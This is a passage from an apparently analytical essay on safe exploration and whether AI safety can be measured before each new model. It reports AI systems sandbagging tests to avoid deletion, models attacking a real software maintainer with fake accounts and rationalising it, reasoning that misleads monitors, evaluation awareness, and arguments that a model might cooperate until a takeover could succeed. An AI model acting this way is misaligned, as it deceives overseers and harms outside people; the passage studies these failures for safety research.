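A larger L only delays the crossing. Safety drops by 1.375 between 2.5 and 2.75, so L would have to be at least 5.5 to allow for that drop. With L = 5.5, the explorer takes 21 safe steps, reaches 2.49, and crosses the cliff on the 22nd. No finite L is large enough, because the same drop occurs over a distance of 0.01 or 0.0001.

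SafeOpt's failure probability δ doesn't cover this case either. It accounts for the chance that noisy readings mislead the algorithm, assuming that f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L. If f is not, the theorem gives no limit on the failure rate. The example has no noise, and the explorer still crosses the cliff every time. So a δ of 1 per cent doesn't estimate the probability of a jump.

### Two functions that agree on everything tested

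A cleverer method would have the same problem unless it made some further assumption. Let f be a function that is safe everywhere, and let g match f on the seed set but be unsafe everywhere else. While an explorer stays in the seed set, its noisy readings have the same distribution under f and g. It is equally likely to leave the seed set in both cases, so if the function is g, its first trial outside is unsafe.

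Suppose a method guarantees a failure probability of at most δ for every possible function. Then the probability that it ever leaves the seed set is at most δ, even on f, where there is no danger. With δ = 0.01, at least 99 per cent of runs would never leave the seed set. The same argument applies later, with all the options tested so far in place of the seed set. A thousand safe trials don't weaken it, because g can match f in all of them.

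The Lipschitz condition solves the problem by ruling out any g that falls too steeply. Any such restriction has to come from something other than the readings, for example from someone who already knows the danger.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that even smoothness and a perfect mentor are not always enough to guarantee safety. In their proof, the agent receives a long series of inputs between 0 and 1. For each input, it either takes one of two actions or asks the mentor for help, and it never observes how risky its actions were.

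The proof divides the range of inputs into equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe. This risk is zero at the edges of the section and greatest in the middle, with a slope no steeper than L. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

Suppose there are a million inputs and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. Then no wrong action carries a risk above 1 in 20,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it gets no information about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of those. It takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. An agent that always copied the mentor would certainly survive.

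Plaut and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the agent asks for help on a vanishing fraction of steps, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if it knows L and all the inputs in advance. Smoothness limits the harm from one error but not the number of errors. They obtain a guarantee by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. Without smoothness, that assumption isn't enough, because any departure from the mentor's choice might be fatal, and they prove that the agent can't reliably avoid every mistake.

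### Leaving room for a jump

If the explorer knows the size of the largest possible jump, it can partly repair the guarantee. Let J be that size, and suppose there is at most one jump. The explorer then certifies an option x′ from a tested option x only if

f(x) − J − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h.

LoSBO's safety proof needs only a small change. Between x and x′, safety can fall by at most L·d(x,x′) gradually and by at most J in the jump, so f(x′) is at least h. J enters the rule in the same way as E, LoSBO's limit on the noise.

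If J is 0.3 on the original line, f(x) = 1 − 0.25x, the explorer's first step is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 instead of 2. It then moves to 2.1, 2.45 and 2.625, and approaches 2.8, where f is 0.3. Without the allowance it would have approached 4. The allowance therefore reduces the explorer's range by 30 per cent, even if no jump ever occurs.

Now suppose a jump does occur, and safety drops by 0.3 just beyond x = 2. The explorer moves from 1.4, where it measured 0.65, to 2.1, where it measures 0.175, which is still safe. Safety has fallen by 0.475 over a distance for which L allows only 0.35, so the explorer can conclude that it has passed the jump. Since there is only one jump, it can remove the allowance and approach the true edge of the safe region, which the jump has moved from 4 to 2.8.

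The explorer would not have noticed a jump of 0.1 at the same place. The total fall would have been 0.275, which gradual change could explain, so the explorer would have had to keep the full allowance. Shorter steps make a jump easier to recognise because L permits less gradual change over a shorter distance.

The repair works only for jumps smaller than the safety margin. The cliff in the opening example drops by 1.375, and the explorer's margin at the start is 1, so an explorer that allowed for such a drop could never leave 0. The number of jumps matters too, because if four jumps of 0.3 could occur within one step, the explorer would need an allowance of 1.2, also more than the starting margin. If jumps were always at least 0.5 apart, the explorer could take steps shorter than 0.5 and allow for only one jump of 0.3 in each. Shah and colleagues' requirement that jumps in AI capability be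 neither too large nor too frequent has a similar purpose, but they give no figures that a developer could use.

Like L, J can't be set from the readings alone, because the largest jump so far is only a lower bound on the largest possible one. For example, a developer might base J on the 15.5-point rise between GPT-4o and o1 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the developer also knew which score was dangerous, it would have to stop once its next model's predicted score came within 15.5 points of it. Stopping there would give up more than a year of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's own version, and the next jump could still be larger than 15.5 points.

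### A cliff at an unknown place

For a permanent catastrophe, such as an irreversible loss of control over AI, the explorer needs to know where the cliff is, and the size of the drop hardly matters. Suppose there is one cliff, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, crossing it is fatal, and nothing gives warning of it. An explorer that moves from 0 to 4 survives with probability 0.6, the chance that the cliff lies beyond 4.

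Taking four steps instead of one doesn't change the explorer's chance of survival, which depends only on its final position. The explorer survives the first step with probability 9/10. If it survives that, its chance of surviving the second is 8/9, and then 7/8 and 6/7 for the next two. The product is 6/10. The intermediate terms cancel in the same way for any other prior (the explorer's beliefs about the cliff before it starts).

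A clean record doesn't necessarily make the next step safer. With the uniform prior, the risk of a one-unit step rises from 10 per cent at 0 to 17 per cent at 4, because the cliff must lie in the rest of the range. If the explorer had initially given a 50 per cent chance to there being no cliff, the risk would rise only from 5 to 6.25 per cent. With a prior concentrated near 0, the risk would fall. The record of four safe steps is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. A developer that cites a series of harmless models as evidence about the next one is also relying on a prior, even if the developer never states it.

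Economists have long studied unknown thresholds like this for groundwater, lakes and the climate. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) models a resource that changes irreversibly if its reserves fall to an unknown level. The user can reach the tipping point, or learn more about where it is, only when reserves fall to a new minimum. Reserves also fluctuate at random, so they can reach a new minimum without any decision by the user, much as new tools can make an AI model more dangerous after its release.

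*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast to develop AI and distinguishes two kinds of hazard. Step hazard comes from building a stronger model with unknown properties, and it grows with the amount of capability gained, regardless of speed. State hazard comes from keeping a model at a given level of capability in existence, and it accumulates every month. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

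In these terms, the journey from 0 to 4 has a step hazard of about 0.51, which gives the same 60 per cent chance of survival. If the explorer spreads the journey over a year, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month, the total hazard rises by 0.12 and the chance of survival falls to 53 per cent. On these figures alone, moving slowly makes the explorer less safe, so any benefit would have to come from safety research that reduces the hazards in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats how much protection a month of research provides as its central unknown, because nobody has measured it in units of hazard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same two kinds of hazard, and safety knowledge also makes development less dangerous in its model.

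*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about technology in general. Running the same risky experiments earlier leaves their total risk unchanged, unless the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. For example, if the hazard rises with the square of the rate, four experiments in one year create 16 units of hazard, while one a year for four years creates 4 in total. AI hazard could rise this way if companies in a hurry tested each model less thoroughly. The paper also argues that if existing technology already carries some risk, some growth carries less total risk than none, because growth can bring better protection sooner.

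### When small steps help

Small steps reduce the danger if a larger overshoot does more harm, if warnings appear before the cliff, or if the explorer can undo the damage. The table shows the first two effects for a move from 0 to 4, with the same uniform prior. The overshoot is how far the explorer goes past the cliff, averaged over all runs, counting runs that don't cross it as zero. The last column assumes that a test reveals any cliff less than 0.5 ahead and that the explorer then stops.

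| Length of step | Chance of crossing, no warnings | Average overshoot, no warnings | Chance of crossing, with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0.8 | 35% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.1 | 0% |

The average overshoot is proportional to step length, so if harm is proportional to overshoot, steps of 1 cause a quarter of the expected harm of a single step of 4. But if every crossing is equally fatal, shorter steps bring no benefit. An AI model that can barely escape from its developer's isolated systems might do less damage than one that escapes easily, which would favour short steps. They lose that advantage if even a narrow escape lets the model make copies of itself that can't be recalled.

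Small steps can also be fast. In one case that Décamps and colleagues analyse, the user would like to extract a large amount of the resource at once, but only if doing so would not cross the tipping point. Since the user can't know whether it would, the best approach is to extract gradually but at a very high rate, to find the tipping point "as fast as possible". The user notices the crossing immediately and can stop without going much further. An AI developer that followed this example would need a reliable test result after each small advance before making the next one.

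If warnings precede a jump, each step must be no longer than the distance between the first warning and the jump. Anthropic's 2023 policy had this structure, with tests spaced more closely than its intended buffer before the point of danger. The explorer in the opening example also took short steps, but there was no warning to find. The existence of a warning zone is therefore another assumption about how safety changes, and it can be wrong in the same way as L.

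If the explorer can undo the damage, it can use a crossing to help locate the cliff. An explorer that crosses in a single step of 4 and returns to 0 has established only that the cliff lies between 0 and 4. With steps of 0.5, it can return to a point less than 0.5 from the cliff and keep almost all the progress that was safe to make. Each crossing still causes some loss, so this explorer needs a limit on total losses, like the conservative bandit's, instead of a guarantee that every trial is safe.

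All these benefits depend on seeing the result of one step before taking the next. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models a catastrophe that follows a crossing only after a random delay, so past experiments may mean that one is already under way. Suppose the explorer's first step has a 10 per cent chance of crossing, and catastrophe follows a crossing after an average of 12 months, with a constant chance each month. The probability that the explorer has already crossed is still 8.6 per cent after two months without a catastrophe, and 3.9 per cent after a year without one.

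If the harm is delayed, an explorer that moves every two months could take several more steps beyond the cliff before anything went wrong. In AI, the delay might come from a flaw that developers unknowingly pass on to later models, or from thieves who wait to use a stolen model. Liski and Salanié measure the danger left over from past experiments and find that the best policy may be to stop experimenting and resume later. Such a pause gives the results of earlier steps time to appear.

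### How much risk of crossing is worth taking?

A safe exploration algorithm rejects any trial it can't certify, however large the possible gain, whereas an economic planner compares the expected gain with the expected loss. In the cliff model, suppose each unit of progress is worth 1 and crossing the cliff causes a loss of K. At position x, a small advance of length s gains s and has a probability of s/(10 − x) of crossing. The advance is worthwhile as long as K/(10 − x) is less than 1, so the planner stops at 10 − K. If K is 6, it stops at 4 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If K is 10 or more, it stays at 0.

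*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) applies this kind of reasoning to the climate. A policymaker faces a temperature threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere within a given range, as in the cliff model. Crossing it abruptly and irreversibly changes how the climate behaves. The policymaker observes the climate's response in each period, and if nothing has changed, the threshold must be higher than the temperature reached so far. The policymaker can change course after a crossing, so the damage depends partly on how well they adapt.

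In their simulations, the possibility of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grew over time, and lowered peak warming on the best path by up to 0.5 °C. Lemoine and Traeger (2016) later found that several thresholds that can interact together nearly doubled the optimal tax today, lowered peak warming by about 1 °C, and raised the cost of delaying good policy until mid-century by nearly 150 per cent. Neither study recommends stopping at the current temperature. The planner accepts some chance of crossing a threshold because it also values what the emissions make possible.

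An unknown threshold is a reason to stop earlier in AI development too, but the climate figures don't carry over, and the method depends on conditions that AI developers may not have. Climate researchers can use physics and records of past climates to judge where a threshold might be, but nobody has a comparable basis for a prior over where a threshold in AI capability lies. Temperature is also measured on a single scale and passes through every intermediate value, so a planner who reacts quickly need not overshoot by much. AI developers can't agree on a scale for capability, and they move from one model to the next without building the models in between.

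The loss is also harder to handle. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the economy continues after the threshold and the policymaker can still act. After human extinction or a permanent loss of control, no one would be able to adapt. The answer would then depend almost entirely on K, and people who disagree about the value of the future could set K very differently.

### Agents that can't stop exploring

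A planner can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that never reach this conclusion. Each agent learns from rewards and is never reset. It is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This requirement is modest, because an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by doing as well as the trap allows.

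Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability one either see the event happen or lose access to it. Losing access means that, from some point on, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to bring about the event with more than negligible probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated". They use this word because an advanced agent in the real world that couldn't destroy itself even if it tried would have lost much of its ability to act.

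The proof, like the argument about f and g, compares two environments that agree on all the evidence so far. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action 20 times and given it up. Some possible environment matches all its experience but would give maximal reward forever after a 21st attempt. The agent must eventually do well in that environment too, so it can't give up after 20 attempts or any other number. As long as the opportunity keeps recurring, it will try every course of action infinitely many times. If one of them has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving even 500 attempts. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and because he never tried, he could never be sure that he wasn't missing out.

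The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that found one could safely stop exploring. Even without this assumption, the result applies to every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time. For agents that are optimal only on average over time, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version, in which either the event happens or the agent no longer has regular opportunities to cause it.

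By contrast, an agent that maximises expected reward under its prior may stop exploring. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and there is a 50 per cent chance that this date never comes. At the start, trying the second action is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1 per cent. Trying again then has an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent does better to keep the certain 0.5. It may miss a better option, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in a dangerous world.

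An AI company is much closer to the second kind of agent. It doesn't have to try everything, and its knowledge of the world lets it dismiss most of the strange possibilities that the theorem requires an agent to test. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon disaster would come, since it concerns an unlimited future. It is more relevant to an industry where some company always tries whatever the others have rejected, because exploration then continues even if one company stops. Although the paper's title refers to the agent's own destruction, the theorem covers any event, including harm to other people.

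Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and asks for help less and less often. They caution that a human mentor may avoid some very dangerous actions only because those actions are complex and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger. Nobody has the experience needed to mentor a model more capable than any yet built.

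## Can the safety of a new model be measured before the next step?

SafeOpt's theorem assumes that measurement errors average to zero, so an explorer can learn the true value by repeating a measurement often enough. Tests of AI models may not meet this assumption. A developer wants to know what a model will do in real use, where it can cause harm, but mostly observes what it does in harmless tests. If models behave better in tests than in real use, the errors all make them look safer than they are, and repeating the tests doesn't average the errors out.

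### Bias in the safety rule

Suppose each reading is y = f(x) + b(x) + noise. The bias b(x) is the amount by which tests overstate the safety of option x on average. Taking 100 readings instead of one cuts the typical random error to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. To stay safe, the explorer must subtract the largest value the bias could have, bₘₐₓ(x), as well as the noise limit E. LoSBO's rule then becomes

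y − E − bₘₐₓ(x) − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h.

LoSBO's proof still holds because it requires only a limit on the size of the errors. An explorer given the exact bias could correct for it without any drawback.

In the earlier worked example, safety was f(x) = 1 − 0.25x, the threshold was 0, L was 0.5 and there was no noise. Suppose tests overstate safety by 0.25x and the explorer doesn't know it. Every reading is then 1, so the explorer always sees a margin of 1 and takes steps of 2, from 0 to 2, 4 and 6. At 6 the true safety is −0.5, which is below the threshold. If the bias grew slightly faster with x, the readings would improve as the options became more dangerous.

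Now suppose the only known limit on the bias is 0.15x, and the true bias is zero. After the correction, the explorer's margin at x is 1 − 0.4x, so the explorer approaches 2.5 instead of 4. Most tests also have a top score. With such a test, expansion must eventually stop if the limit on the bias keeps growing, because once bₘₐₓ(x) is as large as the gap between the top score and the threshold, even a perfect result can't certify anything further.

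Nobody appears to have derived such a limit for tests of AI models. A developer that treats a good test result as a safety margin is in effect setting bₘₐₓ to zero.

### What a clean record covers

Even an unbiased test gives little information about rare failures. If a model passes 300 independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. But a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks would have a 97 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests, and would then fail about 100 times in a million tasks.

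The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the model will encounter. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) tested four frontier models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed instance. This result is reassuring for the situations they built, but a model may behave differently in situations no tester has thought of.

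Some of the most informative failures of 2026 came from situations nobody had meant to create. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

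### When a model recognises the test

Suppose a model attempts something harmful in a fraction r of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does suspect one. If it suspects a test in a fraction q of test runs, the measured rate of harm is (1 − q)·r, which understates r by q·r. If r is 10 per cent and q is 90 per cent, the measured rate is 1 per cent.

They could try to correct the result by dividing it by 1 − q, but the model's awareness of being tested also reduces the number of informative runs. Only 30 of 300 runs would then be informative, and if none of those 30 contained a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. If the model always suspects a test, the result gives no information about what it would do otherwise.

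Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some of these models searched for the program that would grade them. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and rarer when they introduced it. This is better evidence that awareness biases safety tests than a correlation would be, because models that notice tests might also differ in other ways.

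The bias can also make a test understate a model's safety. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well frontier models detect tests, points out that a model may behave badly because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. An explorer that knew the bias went this way would only be too cautious, but one that doesn't know the direction still has to allow for the test overstating safety.

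The effect seems to depend on what kind of test the model suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports, for example, that a model is more likely to comply with a request when it believes someone is testing its capabilities, and advises testers not to rely on a single overall rate of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar view from eight experiments on 37 open models, and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. The formula above therefore needs more than one value of q.

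### The UK AI Security Institute's study of its own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had the chance to compare a real incident with simulated versions of it. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

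Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated why. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

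After the researchers had added about four of the 16 pieces of information, most of Mythos 5's answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A tester who relied on the model's answers would have concluded that about four pieces of information were enough to make it safe.

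Five other models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

Mythos 5 often justified its attack by asserting that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers on this point, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although human programmers commonly have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had rewarded conclusions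 that helped models finish their tasks, but they lacked the information to confirm this.

These errors can also mislead a monitor that relies on the model's account of the facts. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

In the second part of the study, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a specified target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also examined the models' written reasoning to see why the models stopped in the other runs.

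| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
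| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged an attack wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no practical way to succeed. GPT-5.5 therefore resembles the early models in the seed set, which were safe because they were weak, and its score gives little reason to expect a stronger successor to score zero too. The two later OpenAI models in the table did attempt deliveries. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model hit its text-processing limit before the exercise ended.

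The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs, although it identified the purpose correctly 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this. In the worked example, too, an increase in either safety or the bias could improve the readings.

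GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent, by contrast, could be too high. In 89 per cent of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might have attacked less in a real exercise. The researchers nevertheless advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had said so about a real person, and OpenAI found models claiming to be in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

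### Underperforming on purpose

Capability tests can be biased in a similar way. If a model hides an ability, the developer overestimates its safety margin and may give it weaker safeguards than it needs. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, gave o3 a chemistry test. A note in the materials said that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. The experiment shows that a model can underperform when it has a reason to, but not how often this happens in ordinary tests.

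*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined whether testers could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the sandbaggers by studying the models' behaviour and internal workings and by training them further, but could not do so reliably.

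After training on a single correct demonstration of a task, the sandbagging models consistently performed at their full level. Some models that had not been sandbagging also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This ambiguity matters less to a safe explorer than to an investigator, because the explorer can use the higher score whether the model had hidden the ability or learned it from the demonstration. But training can't give a complete upper bound on capability. The method needs a correct demonstration, which testers may not have for a task no human can do. Its success on these deliberately altered models also doesn't guarantee that it will work on a model that learned to underperform on its own.

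### Does the bias grow with capability?

A fixed bias reduces how far an explorer can go, but a growing bias can make unsafe progress look safe. Pachocki warns that as loss falls, auditing will get worse and models will become more aware of tests and training, which implies that bₘₐₓ will grow. A model that recognises training might also behave differently while developers are trying to correct it.

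His colleagues' research gives some grounds for this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two rough indicators of how well monitors can follow a model by reading its reasoning: how much the model can do without writing its reasoning down, and how far it can control what it writes. Models with lower pretraining loss could do more without written reasoning, as draganover found, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call the indicators imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as they scale.

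According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the institute's pre-release tests of finished models also suggest that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* adds that an Anthropic Mythos model behaved as though it recognised a test, with no sign of this in its written reasoning. If that becomes common, testers will underestimate q and therefore the correction they need.

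Not every distortion increases with capability. UK AISI measured how often models try to cheat on tests of hacking ability, and found that every model tried some of the time, with no clear trend from weaker to stronger models. More realistic tests can also make models less aware that they are being tested. A developer therefore can't assume a fixed relationship between bias and capability, and has to estimate the bias again for each new model.

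### The first model that could seize power

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one gap in testing will remain however realistic the tests become. Developers have to do all their testing before an AI is able to kill or permanently overpower humanity, but their methods have to work after it is able to. If an AI tries to take over before that point, it fails and people can study what went wrong, whereas a later attempt would succeed and leave nobody able to correct the mistake. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't reach for repairs once it is in space.

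On this view, safety can drop suddenly even if capability rises smoothly. Suppose every model in a series would seize power if it could, and each is slightly better than the last at planning and hacking. As long as an attempt would fail, each has good reason to cooperate, so its record is clean. Then one more small improvement, perhaps no larger than the previous one, makes success likely, and the same motives lead to catastrophe. The safety function drops sharply at this step, and earlier measurements don't predict the drop because every earlier model had a reason to behave well.

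A tester also cannot safely measure how a model would behave if it could take over, because a test that gave it a real chance to do so would itself be the dangerous trial. A fake chance measures the right thing only if the model believes it is real, and stronger models may be harder to convince. An employer faces a similar problem when hiring a treasurer who has only handled petty cash, since an honest person and a patient thief would have the same record.

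The argument doesn't establish that the models have such motives. If a model doesn't want to take power, gaining the ability needn't change its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares have separate reasons for expecting the motives to be bad, but readers who reject those reasons can still accept the narrower point that clean test results don't settle whether a model is safe.

### Generalising from safe to dangerous situations

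Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risk of an AI takeover, accepts much of the problem but questions how inevitable it is. His 2024 essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* separates several ways humanity could first become vulnerable. A single AI might be able to take over alone, a group might be able to take over by coordinating, or many AIs might together disempower people by each seeking power without coordinating. He thinks it plausible, and worth working for, that no single AI will ever be able to take over alone. The other situations would be harder to avoid in a world that uses superhuman AI agents throughout its economy.

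If a takeover would need the cooperation of many different systems, one model's hidden motives are less likely to decide the outcome. But the outcome would then depend on how the systems behave together, so a developer who tested only one model at a time would miss part of the danger.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, takes up the measurement gap directly. He calls a situation a dangerous input if going rogue could succeed there, and a safe input if it couldn't. Developers need models to behave well on dangerous inputs but can safely test them only on safe ones. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental problem in controlling an AI's motives. His approach has four steps:

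1. Make sure the model follows instructions on safe inputs, using accurate evaluations.
2. Make sure it isn't faking, meaning that it isn't deliberately distorting the evidence about how it would behave on dangerous inputs.
3. Study how its behaviour generalises until developers can justify confidence that it will follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

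The reply depends on its second step. If a model is actively hiding how it would behave, it adapts to whatever the testers do, which biases their results. If it isn't, the remaining question is closer to ordinary science, and developers can study similar changes of circumstance on safe inputs. For example, they might train a model with little authority, then test whether its behaviour changes when it has much more authority but still can't do serious harm. They could repeat the experiment many times and learn from the failures, which they can't do with the real transition.

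Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the final transition differs from all the rehearsals in the one respect that matters. Carlsmith himself says that moving to dangerous inputs may bring new dynamics that disrupt good behaviour. He considers the first three steps deep challenges, doubts that his outline counts as a plan, and hopes that AI labour will greatly speed up the science those steps require. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much confidence rehearsals can provide, not about whether anyone can test the transition directly.

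The AISI incident partly supports both sides. A model attacked a real person, and simulations later reproduced the behaviour, so tests can reveal how a model acts when harm is possible. But Mythos 5 rarely suspected that its alignment was being tested, and the harm at stake was far smaller than in a takeover. The result is weaker evidence about a model that recognises tests and has a strategic reason to pass them.

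### Looking inside, and letting others look

A developer could reduce the bias by examining a model's internal processes as well as its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* finds internal signals of awareness that researchers can alter while the model runs. They can estimate b for a test by comparing the model's behaviour with the signal strengthened and weakened. The estimate can be wrong if altering the signal affects other things too, or if the model has more than one way of recognising a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team with access to the models' internal workings still could not reliably identify the sandbaggers.

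Interpretability, the study of these internal processes, could help even if it were biased. If the explorer had two measurements with valid limits on their errors, it could use whichever gave the higher lower bound on safety. So even if behavioural tests became useless, a method based on internal activity would be enough if someone could show how large its error might be. Without such a limit, agreement between methods still adds some confidence, provided they don't share an error. Carlsmith suggests other routes to transparency, such as building agents from parts whose interactions people can inspect, or eventually moving to a different kind of AI that is easier to understand.

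Outside evaluators address another source of bias, the developer's interest in a good result. They may also find what the developer has overlooked. Anthropic's first scan for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission while assembling transcripts for METR, and found its fourth incident among them. But a model may still recognise a test run by an outside evaluator, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that these evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

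Järviniemi and colleagues had part of that access. Anthropic let them read the model's full reasoning, and the two organisations compared findings but published separately. Such arrangements depend on the developer's consent. In September 2026, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing.

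## What can replace the smoothness assumption?

An explorer needs something that connects the options it has tested with those it hasn't, and a limit on how fast safety changes (the Lipschitz condition) is one possibility. The explorer could also try the new option in a rough approximation first, keep a way to interrupt a trial that goes wrong, ask someone who already knows the dangers, or understand the system well enough to calculate its safety. These four methods rely at least partly on something other than the Lipschitz condition, whereas adding a margin for jumps of known size only loosens it.

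### Cheap trials before expensive ones

Engineers often have a simulator or design model that is cheaper and safer to test than the real machine, but less accurate. Multi-fidelity optimization combines readings from both. Lau, Srivastava and Bopardikar (2023), in *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design*, give the example of robot kits, which share a design but differ slightly from it in practice. They assume that the true function has the form

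f(x) = ρ·m(x) + e(x),

where m(x) is the value in the cheap model, ρ is a constant, and e(x) is the remaining error. An explorer that has already tested every option in the cheap model has only ρ and e left to learn.

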